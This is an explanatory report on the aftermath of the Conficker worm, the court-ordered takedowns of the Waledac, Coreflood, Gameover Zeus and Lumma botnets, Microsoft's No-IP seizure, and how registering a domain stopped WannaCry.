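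*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million people bought the scareware, which cost between $50 and $100. Some of them probably encountered it somewhere other than Conficker, because only about a million addresses were running Conficker C in April 2009, and it is unlikely that almost every victim paid. In 2011 the FBI and police in several other countries arrested people connected with the $72 million scheme.

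Conficker E was the author's last known update. The Rendon Group had seen no new version or instructions by the time it finished its history in June 2010.

### Why there was no larger attack

The defenders credited the blocking with preventing a serious attack. The Rendon Group also records a rival explanation, that the author had never tried very hard or had been scared off by the attention.

The defenders have a good case for Conficker A and B. The upgrades delivered through domains they missed support it, as do the two new versions the author wrote within weeks of the first coordinated blocking. Still, several defenders admitted that a truly determined author would have found another gap.

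Conficker C's author could send any program to the infected machines through the peer-to-peer network, which the defenders could not stop, but used it for less than a month of spam and scareware. Hundreds of thousands of machines were enough for a damaging attack, so the author must have had some reason other than blocking for not launching one.

Unwanted publicity is a plausible reason. Mikko Hypponen of F-Secure told eWeek that Conficker's makers were experts in encryption and programming but probably had little experience of running a botnet, because experienced criminals avoid attention. The defenders would have generated some of that publicity, so they may have deterred the author unintentionally. The author may also have wanted only money. Eugene Kaspersky, quoted in HITB's *Kaspersky impressed with Conficker botnet's slickness* (2009), thought the world was lucky to be facing ordinary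 cybercriminals.

Other theories are harder to test. One was that Conficker was an experiment that had become too successful to use. Rodney Joffe, who by then led the Working Group, dismissed this in a 2010 interview with The Register. Another was that Conficker was meant to divert attention from more profitable malware such as Zeus, which stole banking passwords. Nobody produced evidence of this, but fighting Conficker did draw people away from other threats. One defender told The Rendon Group that Zeus grew so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

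### Later claims about the author

The fullest public account of who wrote Conficker is a June 2019 *New York Times* article by Mark Bowden, a journalist who had written a book about the worm. It appeared ten years after the blocking began. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarises it. Bowden had obtained a December 2015 paper from a restricted journal that US government agencies published for readers with security clearances. The paper was not classified, but few people had seen it. Bowden found that it made a strong case that cybercriminals wrote the worm, rather than academics running an exercise or a government building a weapon.

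Bowden wrote that most experts now believed that Ukrainian criminals had built Conficker as a platform for theft and that it had grown far beyond what they expected or wanted. The attention made it "simply, too hot to use". Joffe had dismissed a similar theory nine years earlier.

Bowden's conclusion fits early clues such as Conficker A's avoidance of Ukrainian keyboards. Kaspersky had also said in May 2009 that he was 60 percent certain the botnet was run from Ukraine. But Bowden acknowledged that some experts still disagreed, and few outsiders could check the paper. Bekker also mentions charges against several Ukrainians and a Swede. But the 2011 arrests concerned the scareware business, and if the author had only rented out the machines, the scareware sellers may not have written the worm.

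### Machines never cleaned

A year after Conficker first appeared, the defenders still controlled the domains of Conficker A and B, but between five and thirteen million computers were running one of the two. Members of the Working Group called their attempts to clean infected machines an "absolute failure" and said they had "barely even touched" the problem. They had contacted internet providers mainly through personal connections, and did not set up a team for this work until after 1 April. One member thought the task had been impossible from the start.

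Conficker C declined much faster, from more than a million addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. It could not infect new computers itself, so each cleaned machine reduced the total. Conficker A and B were still spreading, and in May 2009 Symantec estimated that the worm was infecting 50,000 machines a day, including some that people had already cleaned.

Joffe argued in Canada's *National Post* that the law made matters worse. He wrote that the ban on running programs on somebody's computer without permission was meant for criminals, but it also kept researchers and governments from releasing a program to disable the worm.

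The defenders also found it hard to keep the blocking going. Nearly all the country registries agreed to continue until the end of 2009, but some later said they would stop blocking Conficker C's names because of the cost or doubts about their legal position. The registries needed for Conficker A and B stayed, which was more important because A and B had far more machines and no peer-to-peer network.

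Asghari and colleagues later measured how quickly people cleaned the machines that were still infected. They used the Working Group's sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 and concentrated on 62 countries. Conficker suited the study because its author had abandoned it, so changes in the number of infected machines mostly reflected what owners and internet providers did.

The researchers first needed a fair way to estimate the number of infected machines from IP addresses. German providers typically gave each customer a new address every day, so one infected computer could appear under seven addresses in a week, while a Dutch customer might keep the same address for months. The researchers therefore averaged the number of different addresses seen each hour. This missed machines that were switched off but made the two countries' counts more comparable. They also removed sudden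 drops caused by sinkhole failures and divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers.

In most countries the number of infections rose until late 2010, levelled off and then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. The researchers described the decline with this formula:

bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

Here H is the number of infections at the peak, t_P is the week of the peak, and γ is the weekly rate of decline. In the median country γ was 0.009, so infections fell by 37 percent a year and halved in about a year and a half. Infections fell by 23 percent a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50 percent in the fastest. The decline began before the arrests of 2011.

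Germany, Australia, Japan and several other countries had national centres that passed sinkhole data to internet providers and helped customers clean their computers. The researchers expected faster cleaning there but found no visible effect. A statistical test comparing countries with and without centres gave a p-value of 0.54, so chance could easily account for the difference. With so few centres, the test could have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the German centre said that much of the country's work on Conficker had come before the centre opened in 2010.

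Internet providers may have ignored the warnings. Participants in the German and Dutch programmes said that providers had received the Conficker data, and the researchers suspected that some saw little reason to spend money on a botnet its author could no longer control. If so, cutting off the author made cleaning the machines seem less urgent.

The infected machines were still at risk from other malware. The researchers compared Conficker's sinkhole records with those of Gameover Zeus, a newer botnet, over six weeks in late 2014. About 15 percent of the Gameover Zeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker records. Some of these matches could have been different computers using the same address at different times, but a day-by-day comparison still showed a 6 percent overlap. A computer that had gone years without the Conficker patch was likely to lack other patches too.

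Old software explained part of the difference between countries. Infections peaked higher where more people used Windows XP and Vista, with a correlation of 0.55. Even so, cleanup seemed to be slower than the replacement of Windows XP machines.

Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of the study. About a year later, DomainTools reported that the sinkholes routinely received connections from more than 700,000 infected addresses. Bekker estimated that up to 500,000 machines were still infected in 2019. At the median country's rate of decline, a million infections in September 2014 would have fallen to about 110,000 by then. The estimates come from different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the remaining infections were disappearing even more slowly than the study had found.

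## Coreflood and Gameover Zeus: court orders against unnamed and named operators

Conficker E installed the spam program Waledac on infected machines in April 2009. The Conficker Working Group had blocked domains by agreement with the registries, without court orders. To shut down Waledac, Microsoft instead sued its operators in a federal court in Virginia in February 2010, although it did not know who they were. The US government then brought similar lawsuits to shut down two botnets used to steal from bank accounts. It shut down Coreflood in April 2011 without being able to name any of its operators. By the time it acted against Gameover Zeus in June 2014, it had identified the man it believed to be in charge.

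### Suing people nobody can name

American courts let plaintiffs sue unidentified defendants under a placeholder name, usually "John Doe". Microsoft sued John Does 1 to 27, the unknown people who had registered the domains used to send orders to Waledac's machines. *Civil Cyberconflict* (Hiller, 2015), a legal study of Microsoft's botnet cases, describes the suit in detail. Microsoft accused the defendants of breaking into computers and sending deceptive spam. It also accused them of misusing its trademarks, because Waledac offered victims fake security software under Microsoft's name.

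Microsoft asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that in this instance lasted 14 days. It wanted the judge to issue the order before the defendants learned of the case, because they could otherwise move the botnet to new domains. ICANN's own procedure for domain name disputes is slow enough to give a domain's holder time to do the same.

Federal rules allow an order without notice only if sworn evidence shows that the plaintiff will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the other side can be heard, and the plaintiff's lawyer explains why the court should not require notice. The judge then considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win. Microsoft's lawyers relied on a 1979 case in which the fashion company Louis Vuitton won an order without notice because a defendant who had been warned could have disposed of the evidence.

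A judge can decide all these points without knowing the defendant's name. Microsoft had to prove what the operators were doing and which domains they were using, which it had learned by studying the malware. The order did not depend on the operators obeying it, because it required Verisign, the registry for .com, to lock 277 domain names, remove them from the domain name system and preserve any evidence of misconduct. Microsoft would have needed a name only to collect damages.

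Verisign disabled the domains within 48 hours of the 22 February 2010 order. The defendants still had a right to answer the accusations, so Microsoft began notifying the registrants within the next day. It emailed every address in the registration records, published the court papers on a website and sent copies to China's justice ministry, because many registrants had given Chinese addresses. None of the operators came forward, but they evidently knew about the case. According to Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010), they tried to knock the law firm that had filed the suit off the internet and threatened one of the researchers.

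Stephen Paluck, the owner of debtbgonesite.com, did come forward. He had handed control of the domain to somebody else and said he didn't know a botnet was using it. Microsoft bought the domain from him and helped him clean his computer. Microsoft had listed extra John Does in the complaint to protect the rights of innocent owners like him.

In October 2010 the court ruled for Microsoft by default, because no defendant had answered, and permanently transferred 276 domains to the company. The magistrate judge had found that the operators could revive the botnet if they got the domains back. Microsoft was willing to keep paying for the registrations and had no financial interest in the domains.

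The lawsuit cut off the operators but did not clean any computers, as Cranton, a Microsoft lawyer, acknowledged in *Cracking Down on Botnets* (2010) two days after the order. Waledac's infected computers could also pass messages to one another, so researchers had to disrupt that network separately. *DNS Abuse* (Boscovich), a presentation by another Microsoft lawyer, puts the number of computers cut off from the botnet at 70,000 to 90,000. Microsoft saw no new infections afterwards, but it still counted nearly 64,000 infected addresses in late July and about 58,000 by 30 August.

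### Coreflood and the command to stop

Coreflood had been running for almost ten years and had infected more than two million computers. It recorded what people typed, including banking passwords, which its operators used to transfer money abroad. Krebs on Security (2011), a security news site, lists thefts of $115,771 from a real estate company in Michigan and $241,866 from a defence contractor in Tennessee.

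On 12 April 2011 the US government seized five of Coreflood's command servers and 29 domain names. The malware switched to a new domain twice a month, and investigators had worked out which names it would use. Most of the domain companies were American, and those in Britain, Singapore and Australia cooperated voluntarily. Estonian police seized several older servers later that week.

The Department of Justice explained that if Coreflood's servers were simply cut off, the malware would continue to run and collect passwords. The operators had also been releasing new versions regularly to stay ahead of antivirus software. The government therefore set up substitute servers that replied to infected machines with one of Coreflood's own commands, which made the program stop running.

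Joffe had complained that the law prevented defenders from doing something like this to Conficker. Conficker's signature check would have prevented it too. But Coreflood was an old program and, according to Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011), did not check whether a command came from its operators.

The command did not delete anything, so Coreflood started again whenever the computer restarted. Each time, it contacted the substitute server and received the same command. An infected computer that was online could do little harm as long as the FBI kept a server running.

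### The legal basis for the command

The government used a different legal authority for each part of the operation.

| Action | Authority |
|---|---|
| Seizing the command servers | Search warrants |
| Seizing the domain names | Seizure warrant |
| Recording the IP addresses of infected machines | Court order for collecting connection data |
| Telling Coreflood to stop | Restraining order against 13 John Does |
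| Telling Coreflood to uninstall itself | Written consent of the computer's owner |

The command to stop was the controversial part, because it changed what was happening on computers whose owners were not suspected of anything. Granick, a lawyer, pointed out in *Court Authorizes U.S. Gov't to Kill Zombies* (2011) that a private company that did this without permission could be liable for unauthorised access.

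Coreflood intercepted communications between people and their banks, so the government relied on section 2521 of the federal criminal code, which allows the attorney general to sue to stop illegal wiretapping. While the case is pending, a judge may issue a restraining order or "take such other action" as is necessary to prevent continuing and substantial injury. The government argued that the command was such an action. Granick could find no published decision that had cited the provision.

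It was unclear whether "other action" had any limits, or whether the government could use it against malware that did not intercept communications. Courts usually require a plaintiff seeking an injunction to show irreparable harm and the lack of any other adequate remedy, but the government maintained that it had to prove only a violation and a reasonable likelihood of another. Granick asked whether a judge should demand at least probable cause, the standard for a search warrant, before letting officials interfere with private computers.

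The judge limited the order in other ways. The servers could send the command only to computers reasonably likely to be in the United States. They could record a machine's IP address, its network port and the time of contact, but nothing stored on the computer. Owners could opt out if they wanted to keep Coreflood running. Hiller notes that the order also cited the government's "community caretaking functions", meaning its work to protect the public rather than investigate crime.

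Nobody argued the other side in court. The government sent the papers to the defendants' last known email addresses, and none replied. The *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) then argued that the government's sworn statements were sufficient proof because nobody had disputed them, and the court extended the order. This lack of opposition is a weakness of suing John Does. Criminals have good reason to stay away, and the owners of the infected computers, who might have objected to the command, were not parties to the case.

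Chris Palmer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told iTnews in *Coreflood takedown may lead to trouble* that he was not sad to see the botnet go. But the foundation thought sending commands to strangers' computers was too risky. If nothing terrible happened, it said, that would be due to "sheer luck and surprising politeness on behalf of the malware authors". A command could have hidden effects, and a hospital's computer might fail at a bad moment. Others thought the FBI had been too cautious. In an informal survey that Hiller cites, some security specialists supported removing the malware without asking owners.

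*Botnet Takedowns and the Fourth Amendment* (Zeitlin, 2015) later defended that bolder position. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches and seizures. Zeitlin argues that deleting malware is not a seizure, because the computer's owner has no property interest in the malware, and that sending a command is not a search unless it returns information to the police. Even if courts accept this, it answers only the constitutional objection and does not address the damage to an owner whose computer breaks.

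### How much Coreflood shrank

The government measured Coreflood by counting beacons, the signals that infected machines sent to the substitute servers. Between 13 and 22 April, daily beacons fell by nearly 90 percent in the United States and by more than 75 percent abroad. The government presented the difference as evidence that the order was working.

Beacons from machines abroad fell almost as far as those from American machines, even though the foreign machines never received the command to stop. This suggests that most of the decline had causes other than that command. Coreflood could no longer update itself on either group of machines, so antivirus companies had time to catch up with the latest version. According to Granick, Microsoft also released an update on the day of the seizure that was designed to remove Coreflood. The FBI had begun warning victims as well, though its warnings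 had probably reached few people abroad.

Beacons also count infected computers imperfectly, as the government acknowledged. A computer that restarts several times a day sends several signals. One that stays on after its malware has been stopped sends none, so it would disappear from the American figures while still infected. The last day of the count was Good Friday, when many office computers would have been off. The botnet shrank, but the figures don't show that 90 percent of the machines were clean.

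The command more clearly helped a hospital network that found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Its security chief told the FBI that because the program had stopped, staff could investigate and repair the damage without first rushing to stop data loss.

### Removal with consent

The FBI gave internet providers the addresses of their infected customers, along with a notice to pass on. It could identify some organisations from public records, including 17 state or local agencies, three airports, five banks and about 20 hospitals or health care companies. It sent these organisations a form they could use to authorise the FBI to delete Coreflood.

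Coreflood had a built-in command to uninstall itself. In *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* (2011), an FBI agent told the court that the bureau had successfully tested the command on computers it had infected for the purpose. The command also reversed some of Coreflood's changes to Windows and did not affect the user's files.

By June, the FBI had sent about 19,000 of these commands to computers belonging to 24 victims, all of whom had consented in writing. Krebs on Security reports that none of the victims noticed any harmful effects. The average was almost 800 commands per victim, so one large organisation's consent could cover many machines. The same approach would be far slower with households, because each consent might cover only one computer.

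The FBI then asked the court for permission to turn off the substitute server, which needed constant monitoring, because the botnet had stopped shrinking. It said Coreflood would start running again on the machines that were still infected, but the operators could not reach them without the seized domains. The government still had not identified any of the 13 defendants.

### Gameover Zeus

Gameover Zeus also stole banking passwords, which its operators used to take more than $100 million (Kopytoff, 2014). SC Media put the botnet's size at 500,000 to one million machines. The same gang used another program, Cryptolocker, to encrypt people's files and demand payment to unlock them.

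The operators had designed Gameover Zeus to survive the loss of its servers. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, any infected machine could pass instructions to others. Each machine kept a list of other infected machines, its peers, and regularly checked whether they were still online. If one stopped answering, the machine removed it from the list and requested replacements from the others. If a machine lost touch with all its peers, it used a domain generation algorithm to get a new list from the operators. The algorithm produced 1,000 domain names a week.

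Defenders could not send infected machines a command to stop, because Gameover Zeus accepted only commands signed by its operators. But it did not require a signature on the lists of peers. Security researchers working with the FBI sent the machines the addresses of servers that the defenders controlled, and the machines passed the addresses on to one another. Eventually the real peers dropped out of the lists, and each machine was in contact only with the defenders. This would not have worked on Conficker C, whose machines found one another by scanning the internet.

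The researchers had to block the generated domains at the same time. Otherwise, a machine that had lost its peers would have looked up the domains and reconnected to the operators. The government obtained a restraining order that required several registries to block the names and redirect connections to a substitute server. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024), the order was based on the wiretapping provision from the Coreflood case and section 1345, which allows the government to sue to stop fraud.

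The operation began in late May 2014. On 2 June the government announced it and unsealed criminal charges against Evgeniy Bogachev, a 30-year-old Russian. A grand jury in Pittsburgh had indicted him on 14 counts, including computer hacking, bank fraud and money laundering. The civil suit that produced the restraining order also named Bogachev but listed other gang members only by their online nicknames. As with Waledac and Coreflood, the registries did not need the defendants' real names to carry out the order.

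### The infections and the new version

In a July progress report, the Department of Justice told the court that nearly all active infected machines were now communicating only with the substitute server. The number of infected machines had fallen by 31 percent in about six weeks. The takeover had cut off the operators almost completely, but more than two thirds of the computers still had the malware. Some were still contacting sinkholes in late 2014, when Asghari and colleagues compared them with machines infected by Conficker.

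On 10 July, at almost the same time as that report, the security company Malcovery found spam emails carrying a new version that shared much of Gameover Zeus's code. Its makers had removed the peer-to-peer network, which had made the original so difficult to take over, and relied on domain generation. Researchers could once again work out the names in advance and register some of them. The June order did not cover the new names, but the makers could not use the new version to recover the machines they had lost, so they had to infect computers all over again.

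The new version appeared five weeks after the government publicly charged Bogachev. Whoever released it, the charges had not deterred everyone with access to the code.

### What naming Bogachev added

Once the government had identified Bogachev, it could put pressure on him personally. In February 2015 it offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction, a reward announced in *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Announces Reward for Cyber Fugitive* (Caldwell). In December 2016 the US Treasury sanctioned him, which froze any assets he had under US jurisdiction and barred Americans from doing business with him. He also risked arrest if he travelled to a country that extradites suspects to the United States.

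None of this led to Bogachev's arrest. Russia does not extradite its citizens, and the reward was no help as long as Russian police would not act. Sanctions probably made it harder for him to spend money abroad, but it is difficult to tell how much they affected someone who already dealt in stolen money and stayed in Russia. They also did not stop his associates. In 2019 the Treasury said that Maksim Yakubets, who had helped move the money stolen with Gameover Zeus, had gone on to lead Evil Corp, the gang behind another program that stole banking passwords.

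Naming a suspect worked better against Kelihos, a spam botnet with a similar peer-to-peer design. In April 2017 Spanish police arrested Peter Levashov, a Russian who was on holiday in Barcelona, and the US government began taking over the botnet within days. Spain extradited Levashov, and he pleaded guilty in 2018. The arrest depended on knowing who he was and on his leaving Russia. In a technical operation similar to the one against Gameover Zeus, the FBI gave infected machines new routing information so that they communicated only with a sinkhole.

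Naming someone can also harm the wrong person. In an earlier case over the Kelihos botnet, in September 2011, Microsoft sued Dominique Piatti, whose company gave out web addresses, and 22 John Does. eWeek reported that this was the first time Microsoft had named defendants in a takedown. Microsoft said that naming them would help expose how domain providers enable crime when they fail to check who their customers are. A month later it concluded that Piatti was not involved in running the botnet and dropped the case against him. A John Doe suit may be unfair to people who never learn of it, but it does not publicly accuse anyone by name.

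### No-IP and the innocent users of seized domains

Four weeks after the government announced the Gameover Zeus operation, Microsoft cut off many people who had nothing to do with malware. It had obtained a court order against No-IP, a Nevada company that provides domain names for computers whose IP addresses keep changing. For example, a customer can choose a name under one of No-IP's domains and use it to reach a home security camera even after the internet provider has assigned a new address. Criminals used the same service to communicate with infected machines.

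Microsoft had found more than 18,000 No-IP names connected with two families of malware. It persuaded a federal judge, without notice to No-IP, to give it control of more than 20 of the company's main domains, though it could have asked for only the names connected with the malware. Customers had created millions of names under those domains. Microsoft planned to send the malicious traffic to a sinkhole and let everything else through.

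The filtering failed when Microsoft took over on 30 June 2014. No-IP said about four million names belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working, and that Microsoft's servers could not handle the volume of lookups. Microsoft blamed a technical error. It began returning the domains within days, but some customers had no service for much of that time. On 9 July the two companies settled, and Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

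The usual argument for secrecy was weak here. Waledac's operators would have moved their botnet if warned, but No-IP was a known business with an office in the same state as the court. No-IP complained that Microsoft had never contacted it and said it would have disabled the malicious names if asked. Microsoft replied that No-IP had not done enough about abuse of its service. Even if that was true, it did not justify exposing every customer to the risk of a failed filter, and a judge who heard only from Microsoft had little chance to discover that risk.

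Microsoft had named two suspected malware authors in this case, one in Kuwait and one in Algeria, but identifying them did not protect No-IP's customers. The number of bystanders at risk depended on how many other people used the seized domains. With Waledac, one owner is known to have been affected, because nearly all the domains existed only to run the botnet. A domain shared by thousands of customers requires much more care, including asking the company that runs it to disable individual names.

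The risk was already apparent in 2012, when a court gave Microsoft control of more than 70,000 domains connected with a Chinese internet company. Microsoft told Krebs on Security that it saw connections from more than 35 million addresses within hours. Anyone who takes over domains on this scale immediately has to run a service for millions of people.

### Later court orders

Plaintiffs have continued to sue operators they cannot name. When the government helped shut down Avalanche in 2016, it filed a civil suit against "flux" and "flux2", the online names used in the Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion* (2016). Microsoft's 2020 lawsuit over the Necurs botnet, *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, ended like the Waledac case, with a default judgment and a permanent injunction.

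The bigger change was a December 2016 amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. It lets one judge authorise remote searches of computers damaged by malware across the country if they are in at least five districts. Before then, a judge could generally issue a search warrant only for property in the judge's own district. Botnets typically reach all 94 federal districts, and the Department of Justice considered it impossible to coordinate that many warrants. Under the amended rule, officers must make reasonable efforts to notify the computers' owners, though a judge may let them do so after the search.

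The government has to show probable cause to get a warrant, which addresses one of Granick's questions. Warrants also replaced the written consent that the FBI had collected in the Coreflood case. In 2021 the FBI used such a warrant to delete hackers' remote access tools from unpatched email servers without asking the owners first. James Dempsey, a legal scholar quoted in Lawfare, wrote that the government had "crossed a Rubicon". Between August 2024 and January 2025 the FBI used the same power to remove PlugX, a spying program, from thousands of computers.

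Of the two laws behind the Coreflood and Gameover Zeus orders, one covers certain kinds of fraud and the other illegal interception, so neither clearly applies to a botnet that only knocks websites offline. The Congressional Research Service describes a bill, which Congress did not pass, that would have let prosecutors seek an injunction against anyone who damaged at least 100 computers within a year, including by keeping control of malware on them.

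In May 2025 a civil order from a federal court in Georgia allowed Microsoft to seize or block about 2,300 domains used by Lumma, a program that criminals rented to steal passwords. Microsoft had found Lumma on more than 394,000 Windows computers in the previous two months. It directed over 1,300 of the domains to its sinkholes. Microsoft knew Lumma's main developer by an online name, Shamel, but nobody arrested him. By July, security companies were reporting that Lumma was active again on new servers.

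Judges sometimes refuse requests to act without notifying the defendants. In *JustM2J LLC v. Brewer* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, the plaintiff sued three named people and one John Doe over malware that had stolen $13 million in cryptocurrency. It asked the judge to freeze the wallets holding the money before the defendants learned of the case. The judge refused, but left the plaintiff free to ask again and let it start gathering some evidence early. Midpage's case summary *JustM2J LLC v. Brewer* (2025) explains that the plaintiff wanted this evidence to identify the unknown attackers.

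## WannaCry: the domain that stopped a worm

Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British researcher, stopped WannaCry on 12 May 2017 by registering a domain name. He did not know that registering it would stop the worm. The domain cost him $10.69, according to PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there's an internet outage*. To stop Coreflood from running on infected computers, the FBI had needed a court order and a server that could send one of the malware's own commands.

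WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands money to unlock them, in this case $300 in Bitcoin. It was also a worm and, like Conficker, got in through a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It exploited the flaw with code called EternalBlue, which apparently came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had stolen the code and published it online. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, two months before the outbreak, but many organisations had not installed it.

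Early reports blamed Windows XP, a 16-year-old system that Microsoft no longer supported. In *WannaCry Aftershock*, a 2019 study for the security company Sophos, Mackenzie found that more than 97 percent of detections during the outbreak came from the newer Windows 7.

### 12 May, hour by hour

Cisco's records show that computers began looking up WannaCry's domain at about 8:00 UTC, which was 9:00 in Britain. Hutchins was on a week's leave. According to his blog, MalwareTech, he checked a British platform for sharing threat reports at about 10:00, saw only a few ordinary ransomware cases and later went out to lunch. When he came home at about 14:30, hospitals across the country were reporting infections. He doubted that so many health workers had opened malicious emails at the same moment, so he suspected that the malware was spreading by itself.

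A fellow researcher known as Kafeine gave him a copy, which he ran on an isolated machine. The worm tried to contact an unregistered domain, and he registered it at once. He usually did this with botnets, and he expected the domain to show him how many machines were infected and where they were.

Before the registration took effect, Hutchins ran the program again. It encrypted the dummy files he had left for it, then began contacting random IP addresses on the port that Windows uses for file sharing. He posted this on Twitter and asked whether anyone could confirm it.

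Seconds after the domain started working, an analyst from Talos, Cisco's security research group, asked Hutchins for the sample. The analyst could not get it to do anything. Hutchins had no time to find out why, because his sinkhole servers were close to their limit. A very large botnet he had redirected to them the week before was using up the bandwidth.

At 6:23 pm Hutchins asked a colleague to check whether the worm would move on to other domains, as malware with a domain generation algorithm does. About five minutes later the colleague reported that registering the domain had triggered the encryption. Kafeine then pointed Hutchins to a post by Darien Huss of the security company Proofpoint, who had concluded that registering the domain had instead stopped the malware from running.

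Hutchins settled the question by running the program twice. The first time, nothing happened. He then edited the computer's hosts file, a local list of addresses that takes precedence over the domain name system, so that any connection to the domain would fail. When he ran the program again, it encrypted the machine. The only difference between the runs was whether the program could reach the domain, so registering it had prevented the encryption.

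TechCrunch interviewed the researchers in 2019 and describes a slower process. Hutchins had asked Jamie Hankins to look at the code, and the two needed about 45 minutes to understand a short passage that Hankins said was not complicated. For part of that time they were unsure whether to keep the domain up. If they had trusted the first report and taken it down, the worm would have started spreading again.

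### The check

The worm ran through these steps each time it started:

```
try to open the web address
if a server answers:
    exit
if no server answers:
    install the worm so that it starts with Windows
    attack other computers for 24 hours
    meanwhile, encrypt the files and demand payment
```

The address was iuqerfsodp9ifjaposdfjhgosurijfaewrwergwea.com, and every copy of the original worm contained it. *WannaCry* (2017), a review of the attack published that December by Kryptos Logic, where Hutchins and Hankins worked, reproduces the code. The program did not read the page that came back or check who had sent it. Conficker's author had used a digital signature to keep strangers from controlling the worm, but anyone who bought the domain could stop WannaCry. One registration also protected every computer that could reach the domain, whereas the file that blocked the NotPetya malware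 a month after WannaCry had to be on each computer.

WannaCry checked for the domain only when it started running. A copy that had already failed to find the domain kept encrypting files and attacking other machines after Hutchins registered the name. It checked again only when the computer restarted.

A running copy could therefore still break into an unpatched neighbour. It used EternalBlue to plant a second stolen tool, DoublePulsar, which gave it a hidden entrance for loading and starting a new copy of the worm. The new copy contacted the domain, got an answer and exited before it had installed itself or touched any files, so the victim noticed nothing.

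### A kill switch or a badly designed test

People soon called the domain a kill switch, believing that WannaCry's authors had wanted a way to stop the worm if it got out of control. Hutchins thought it was more likely a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated system that imitates a normal computer. Some sandboxes answer every request for a web address, even one that does not exist, so that the malware behaves as if it were online. A program can detect this by requesting a domain that nobody has registered. If it gets an answer, it is probably in a sandbox, and it can exit before the analyst learns anything.

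Necurs, an older malicious program, used the same trick. It looked up five random domain names and exited if all five led to the same IP address. Registering one of those names does not stop Necurs, because it picks new ones each time. WannaCry used one fixed name, so once Hutchins had registered it, every copy behaved as though it were in a sandbox.

Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, found neither explanation satisfactory. Malware authors know that researchers quickly register any unclaimed domain they find in a program. An author who wanted a private off switch, or a reliable test for sandboxes, had much better ways to build one.

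This objection is stronger against the theory that the switch was deliberate. Its authors would have had to accept that a stranger would probably use it within hours, which defeats the purpose of a worm meant to collect ransoms. The sandbox theory requires only one mistake, using a fixed domain name where Necurs used random ones, and it explains why any response made the program exit. Mackenzie also considers the sandbox theory more likely, but notes that only the authors could confirm it.

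A third theory, that Hutchins had written the check himself to become a hero, spread after US authorities arrested him in Las Vegas in August 2017 on charges of creating other malware as a teenager. But finding the domain took no inside knowledge. In *On why MalwareTech was the first to find the WannaCry killswitch*, scrapbird examined a later sample of the worm and found its domain in three places where analysts routinely look: the readable text in the file, the record of its network traffic and the first function of the program. Grooten likewise thought that somebody was bound to register the name and that Hutchins was merely first.

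Hutchins pleaded guilty to the earlier offences, which had nothing to do with WannaCry. In July 2019 a judge sentenced him to a year of supervised release and no prison time. According to MIT Technology Review's *A light sentence for a famous hacker*, the judge spoke at length about how to weigh those crimes against his later work.

### What the domain could not do

Registering the domain did not help people whose files WannaCry had already encrypted. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry: Two Weeks and 16 Million Averted Ransoms Later* (2017) estimates that the worm damaged a few hundred thousand machines before the registration. Victims needed backups to recover their files. Mackenzie warned that paying was useless, because the attackers neither monitored the payments nor supplied a tool to unlock the files. A few people were still paying two years after the attack.

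The domain also protected only those computers that could reach it. Many companies require their computers to connect to the internet through a proxy, an intermediate server that filters traffic. WannaCry tried to connect to the domain directly. This failed on such networks, so the worm went ahead as if nobody had registered the domain.

Other networks could not reach the domain because some firewall operators and internet providers had blocked it as malicious. They had seen that it appeared in the malware's code, and companies had usefully blocked Conficker's domains in the same way. Blocking WannaCry's domain let the worm run again for everyone behind the block. Advice to block malware's domains is sound only if somebody has first worked out what the malware does when it cannot reach them.

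The domain also did not fix the flaw that the worm exploited. Kryptos Logic describes one unnamed organisation whose network made no contact with the sinkhole in the first 72 hours. A single infection appeared on 18 May, and by 25 May the sinkhole had logged almost 150,000 contacts from that network. The company guessed that the organisation might have unblocked the domain to make cleaning up safer. The organisation's machines were still vulnerable a week after the attack.

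Kryptos Logic saw thousands of businesses in a similar position and suspected that many did not know, because nothing visible happened on their computers. Mackenzie points out that the patch keeps the worm out, but a computer infected before it was patched can go on attacking others.

### New versions

Hutchins had warned that the authors could remove the check and try again. Within two days, people who were probably not the original authors were circulating altered copies.

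The first had a new domain. Kaspersky traced it to a user in Russia at 01:53 GMT on 14 May. Whoever made it had changed two letters near the beginning of the name, from "iuqe" to "iffe", and left the check in place. In *WannaCry*, the researcher Matthieu Suiche, writing as msuiche (2017), reports that he found the new name within a minute of getting a sample. He registered it and pointed it at the same sinkhole. By the time he announced this, about 10,000 machines in 76 countries had contacted it.

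On 15 May another version appeared, with a domain that began with "ayylmao". Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the company registered the domain and received about one connection a second over the next few hours. By then the outbreak was subsiding. Kaspersky detected a sixth as many attacks that Monday as at the same time on Friday. Ullrich's *WannaCry/WannaCrypt Ransomware Summary* (2017) confirmed the third domain and announced that the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer monitoring group, was returning its alert level to normal.

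Kryptos Logic found it odd that these versions had a check at all, since anyone who wanted money or damage could have removed it. The company concluded that somebody with basic skills had edited the original file, perhaps intending researchers to find the new domains. A criminal might also have misunderstood the check's purpose. The check could still stop both versions, and researchers used it before either had spread far.

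The version Hutchins had feared, with no working check, also turned up on 14 May. Somebody uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. Suiche found that it could spread but not encrypt anything, because the compressed archive containing the encryption program was damaged. He expected the attackers to fix this soon.

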